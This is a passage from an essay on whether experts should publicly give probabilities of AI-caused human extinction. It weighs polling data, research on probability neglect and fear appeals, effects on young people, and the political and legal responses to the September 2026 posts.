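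The polls provide only a rough baseline from before the episode. Between 2024 and spring 2026, the share of Americans who chose "scared" to describe their feelings about advances in AI went from 22% to 23%, and the share who chose "concerned" went from 49% to 47%. Fear on this measure was common but steady, which doesn't rule out a sharp rise in September. To detect one, researchers would have needed to give the same people a standard anxiety questionnaire before and after the posts and ask which reports they had seen.

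Distress alone is also not enough reason to stay silent. If the danger is real, some fear is appropriate, as it is for a patient who receives a serious diagnosis. In 1961, American doctors who preferred not to tell patients they had cancer could also have cited distress. The objection is stronger when the fear goes beyond what the speaker believes, as when a reader sees "10% by 2030" attributed to the wrong person.

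### Probability neglect

In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that when a danger arouses strong emotions, people think about how bad the outcome would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. One of the experiments behind this idea comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, or a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. The typical answers were:

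| Outcome to avoid | At a 1% chance | At a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People would pay eighteen times as much to avoid a near-certain loss of money as to avoid an unlikely one. The same change in probability raised the amount they would pay to avoid a shock by less than half. That amount seems to have depended mostly on the thought of being shocked at all.

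If people respond to the prospect of extinction as they do to the shock, hearing "AI could kill all humans" would frighten them much the same whether the stated probability was 1% or 10%. Experts who leave out the figure to spare people's feelings would then achieve very little, because they would still be describing the frightening outcome. But this would also weaken the argument from clarity, since frightened listeners would ignore the figure that was supposed to inform them.

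People may not react to the risk of extinction as they do to the risk of an electric shock. Everyone can imagine a shock, but Hubinger didn't explain how AI would kill people, so many readers may have had no picture in mind. When a danger doesn't arouse much feeling, people often treat a small probability as if it were zero. A figure might then do more good, because it would tell them that the expert doesn't think the danger is negligible. Different readers of the same post could easily make each of these mistakes.

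### A threat with nothing to do about it

Health researchers have long studied *fear appeals*, messages that try to change behaviour by describing a danger. In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, Kim Witte (1992) proposed that people who hear such a message first consider whether the threat is serious and applies to them. If it does, they consider whether some action would reduce it and whether they can take that action. If they believe both, they try to control the danger, for example by giving up smoking. Otherwise, they try to control their fear by denying the danger, avoiding the subject or turning against the messenger.

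The September posts suggested nothing that ordinary readers could do about the threat. Witte's theory therefore predicts roughly what Forlini did, and some of the anger critics directed at the two researchers.

Later evidence is more favourable to frightening messages. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 127 papers covering more than 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour modestly in the intended direction (*d* = 0.29). They worked better when they told people what to do, and the analysis found no conditions in which they reliably backfired. Most of these studies concerned things an individual controls, such as using sunscreen or getting a vaccination. No individual can protect themselves from extinction, so the results may not apply to warnings about AI catastrophe.

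People can act collectively, though, and an expert can tell them how. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. A researcher who gives a p(doom) and then names a bill, or the kind of test companies should have to pass, gives those people a way to act on their worry. Given the research on fear appeals, experts who have a proposal have a good reason to present it alongside the number.

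### Adults under 30

Young people have more of their lives ahead of them and spend more time where clips circulate, so they might be expected to take such warnings hardest. In April 2023 they did seem the most worried. YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. By spring 2026 the gap had disappeared, as YouGov (2026) shows:

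| Age | Very or somewhat concerned | Not at all concerned | Not sure | "Scared" about advances in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 43% | 8% | 22% | 20% |
| 30–44 | 43% | 20% | 19% | 23% |
| 45–64 | 48% | 17% | 16% | 24% |
| 65 and over | 44% | 17% | 15% | 24% |

In the poll, young adults were less likely than older ones to dismiss the danger completely, but no more likely to be very concerned or scared. The youngest group had 282 people and the oldest 209, so the poll could have missed a ten-point difference between them but was very unlikely to miss a thirty-point one. Politico's September poll found concern in all age groups.

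Young adults have also grown more worried about AI because of jobs. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on interviews from 22 to 28 June, links their wariness to jobs. According to SmarterArticles, Pew found that 55% of under-30s were more concerned than excited about AI, the first time a majority had been. Gallup (2026) found that the share of adults aged 18 to 29 who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Generation Z was the most pessimistic generation about jobs. All this came before Hubinger's post. Anyone who surveys students about "AI anxiety" now will need to ask about work and extinction separately.

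These pollsters interviewed only adults, so their results can't show how 13-year-olds react to hearing that AI may kill everyone before they turn 25. Most of those worried about young people have that reaction in mind.

### Clips, creators and teenage odds

Young people are more likely than their parents to see an expert's p(doom) without its explanation. In a 2024 study, *America's News Influencers*, Pew found that 37% of adults under 30 regularly got news from influencers on social media, compared with 21% of all adults. Some creators explain things better than a newspaper would, and their followers may trust them more, but an expert cannot control which creators repeat the figure.

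In *Teen Expectations for Significant Life Events*, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000) analysed American 15- and 16-year-olds' estimates of the chances of various things happening to them. The teenagers' estimates were mostly reasonable for ordinary events, such as still being in school a year later, but not for death. On average they gave themselves close to a one-in-five chance of dying before they were 20, when the true figure was well under 1%. Many had answered 50%, which Fischhoff suspects often means "I don't know" or "it could go either way".

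Many teenagers already overestimate their chance of an early death, so a teenager who hears "10%" may take it as a modest number. Or they may understand only that a catastrophe might or might not happen. Adults have similar trouble, as their unstable answers to the Forecasting Research Institute showed. Both groups would benefit from a comparison or an explanation alongside the figure.

### Children and earlier threats

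Children have also grown up with an earlier threat of catastrophe, nuclear war. In the 1960s and again around 1980, many American schoolchildren told psychiatrists and psychologists that they expected one. Beardslee and Mack questioned about 1,100 students between 1978 and 1980 for a task force of the American Psychiatric Association, and many wrote that the threat affected how they thought about their future. In national surveys, the share of high-school seniors who often worried about nuclear war rose from under 10% in the mid-1970s to about 30% in 1982.

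Critics pointed out that Beardslee and Mack's students weren't a random sample and that the questionnaire brought up nuclear war. The child psychiatrist Robert Coles, who spent years interviewing children from many backgrounds, found intense nuclear fear mainly among the children of well-off parents active in the movement against nuclear weapons. Poorer children had more immediate worries. This suggests that the adults around a child may influence the child's fears more than a distant expert's statement does, and that AI researchers' children could be more exposed to fear about AI than most.

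In *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders among young adults* (2004), Poikolainen and colleagues reported on a five-year follow-up of Finnish adolescents who had answered questions just before the Gulf War of 1991. Those who often feared nuclear war had about twice the odds of a common mental disorder five years later. The researchers measured the fear first, so the later disorder can't have caused it. But teenagers who were already prone to anxiety may have been more likely both to fear war and to become ill, so a study of this kind can't establish the causal claim in its title.

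The best-known recent survey is about climate change. *Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government responses to climate change* (Hickman et al., 2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, 56% agreed that "humanity is doomed", and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. Those who thought their governments were failing tended to be more distressed.

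These results are a poor basis for predicting how people will respond to warnings of AI catastrophe. Hickman and colleagues surveyed people once, through an online panel, so they couldn't show whether hearing about climate change caused the distress. They used their own questions instead of a clinical test. A young person who ticks "humanity is doomed" may be expressing anger at politicians more than an expectation of extinction. Respondents could see floods and heatwaves for themselves, and children during the Cold War knew that the missiles existed and who might fire them. Human extinction caused by AI is a stranger and more disputed idea, which could make it easier to dismiss or harder to put out of mind.

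The link with government failure fits Witte's theory. Young people may cope better with a danger when they think somebody competent is dealing with it. Hubinger told his readers that Anthropic had no plan yet for superintelligence. That might trouble a 15-year-old more than the percentage did.

### Extra weight or extra exposure

There is good evidence that young people are more likely than older people to see these announcements, but little evidence that the same announcement affects them more. The age gap in concern in the 2023 poll may itself have partly reflected exposure. In that poll, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never did, and younger adults were probably the heavier users. Three years later, when far more people of every age had used AI, the age gap had disappeared.

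Still, there are reasons for care that don't depend on proving greater weight. Children can't vote, so they have even less power than adults to act on a warning. They are also making decisions about school and work that assume a long future. A student who concludes from a 10% chance of extinction that studying is pointless has made a mistake, because there is a 90% chance of needing the qualification. Experts who speak to young audiences can prevent this by giving both halves of their estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 10% also believes humanity will probably be fine, and can truthfully say so. (Yudkowsky can't, but he could still tell students that most experts disagree with him.)

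An expert visiting a school, or appearing on a channel that teenagers watch, could also say who is working on the problem and leave time for questions. A teacher who knows the students can judge better than a stranger whether to raise extinction at all. But an expert should still give the estimate to a 16-year-old who asks. Young people will live longest with the results of today's decisions, so they have at least as strong a claim as adults to know about them. They can also find Hubinger's post in seconds, and if adults evade their questions, they will have to interpret it alone.

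A researcher who posts publicly can't reach adults without also reaching children, so the choice is to write something suitable for everyone or say nothing. The things that help teenagers, such as a date, a plain explanation and something people can do, also help adults.

### Belief without pressure

Fear of AI has so far produced little political pressure from ordinary voters. In The Argument's poll, 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. About 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, including 25% who didn't name it as a top issue and about 2% who did. Based on these rounded figures, about 7% of those who expected extinction named AI (2 ÷ 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). Believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have made almost no difference to people's political priorities.

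SmarterArticles finds the same gap in street protests. About 300 people marched through London on 28 February 2026 in what PauseAI, which organised the march with Pull the Plug, called the largest AI safety protest ever. The article also notes that AI was missing from the 16 national worries Gallup measured in March, but this is weaker evidence because Gallup, not its respondents, chose the list.

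The poll and the march came before the September posts, so they can't show that the posts failed. But they count against the assumption that people who accept a high probability of extinction will act on it. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger will seem theoretical to people until they see AI affecting their own lives, after which opinion may change very quickly. If he is right, a break-in by AI agents may influence more voters than an expert's p(doom).

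People also agree more about the danger than about what to do. In Politico's poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. But 58% of Harris's voters wanted to pause development, compared with 44% of Trump's, while 40% of Trump's voters and 28% of Harris's wanted to continue because of the benefits. This fits the argument from the division of labour, since people can accept similar odds and weigh the gains and losses differently. But the parties may be diverging on the danger itself. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

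The answers also depend on the choices pollsters offer. Politico asked respondents to choose between pausing and continuing, and 48% chose to pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% preferred to slow down, while 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. A politician could cite either poll as a mandate.

### The Senate and the courts

Politicians responded faster than voters, though not all of their actions resulted from the September posts. According to SmarterArticles, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their plan to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, and formally presented the bill on 23 September. The posts can't have caused the plan, but they probably helped cause the Senate briefing, which Sanders called within days of them. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could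 End Humanity* (2026) reported on 16 September that Senator Chris Van Hollen said the country should "pump the brakes" until it had rules, including mandatory safeguards and testing. Trump, by contrast, told a reporter who asked on 11 September that he wasn't concerned about extinction, and that his concern was losing to other countries.

If Hubinger's 10% figure mattered, a figure of 3% or 30% should have drawn a different response. Sanders wanted a ban before he had any figure from Hubinger. Van Hollen's call for safeguards would make sense at any of these probabilities, and so would Trump's refusal to worry. Darren Jones is the closest to an exception, because he cited Hubinger's comments when he called for a treaty. But in those comments Hubinger also admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet, which is at least as good a reason for a treaty as the percentage. No politician in these accounts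 used the 10% to work out how much safety was worth paying for, which is the use Jeffrey had in mind.

The figure may have mattered earlier. "More than 10%" gave editors a headline, and without the headlines Sanders might have found fewer senators willing to attend. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

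A warning can help a plaintiff show that a company's leaders believed their product was dangerous and carried on, even if the estimate behind it is worthless as a forecast. For this, the plaintiff needs the leaders to have acknowledged the danger but doesn't need a percentage, though one could strengthen the case. The company's lawyer can describe "potential risks" as routine caution, but would find it harder to describe Amodei's 25% that way. The defence could cite Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that nobody can know such a figure, and say that it therefore proves nothing about the product.

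The suit may also discourage experts from sharing their estimates in future. If a sincere p(doom) can be used as evidence against the speaker's employer, company lawyers have a reason to tell staff to stop giving one. The public would then hear fewer estimates from the people whose beliefs it has the most right to know, and more from commentators who don't face that legal risk.
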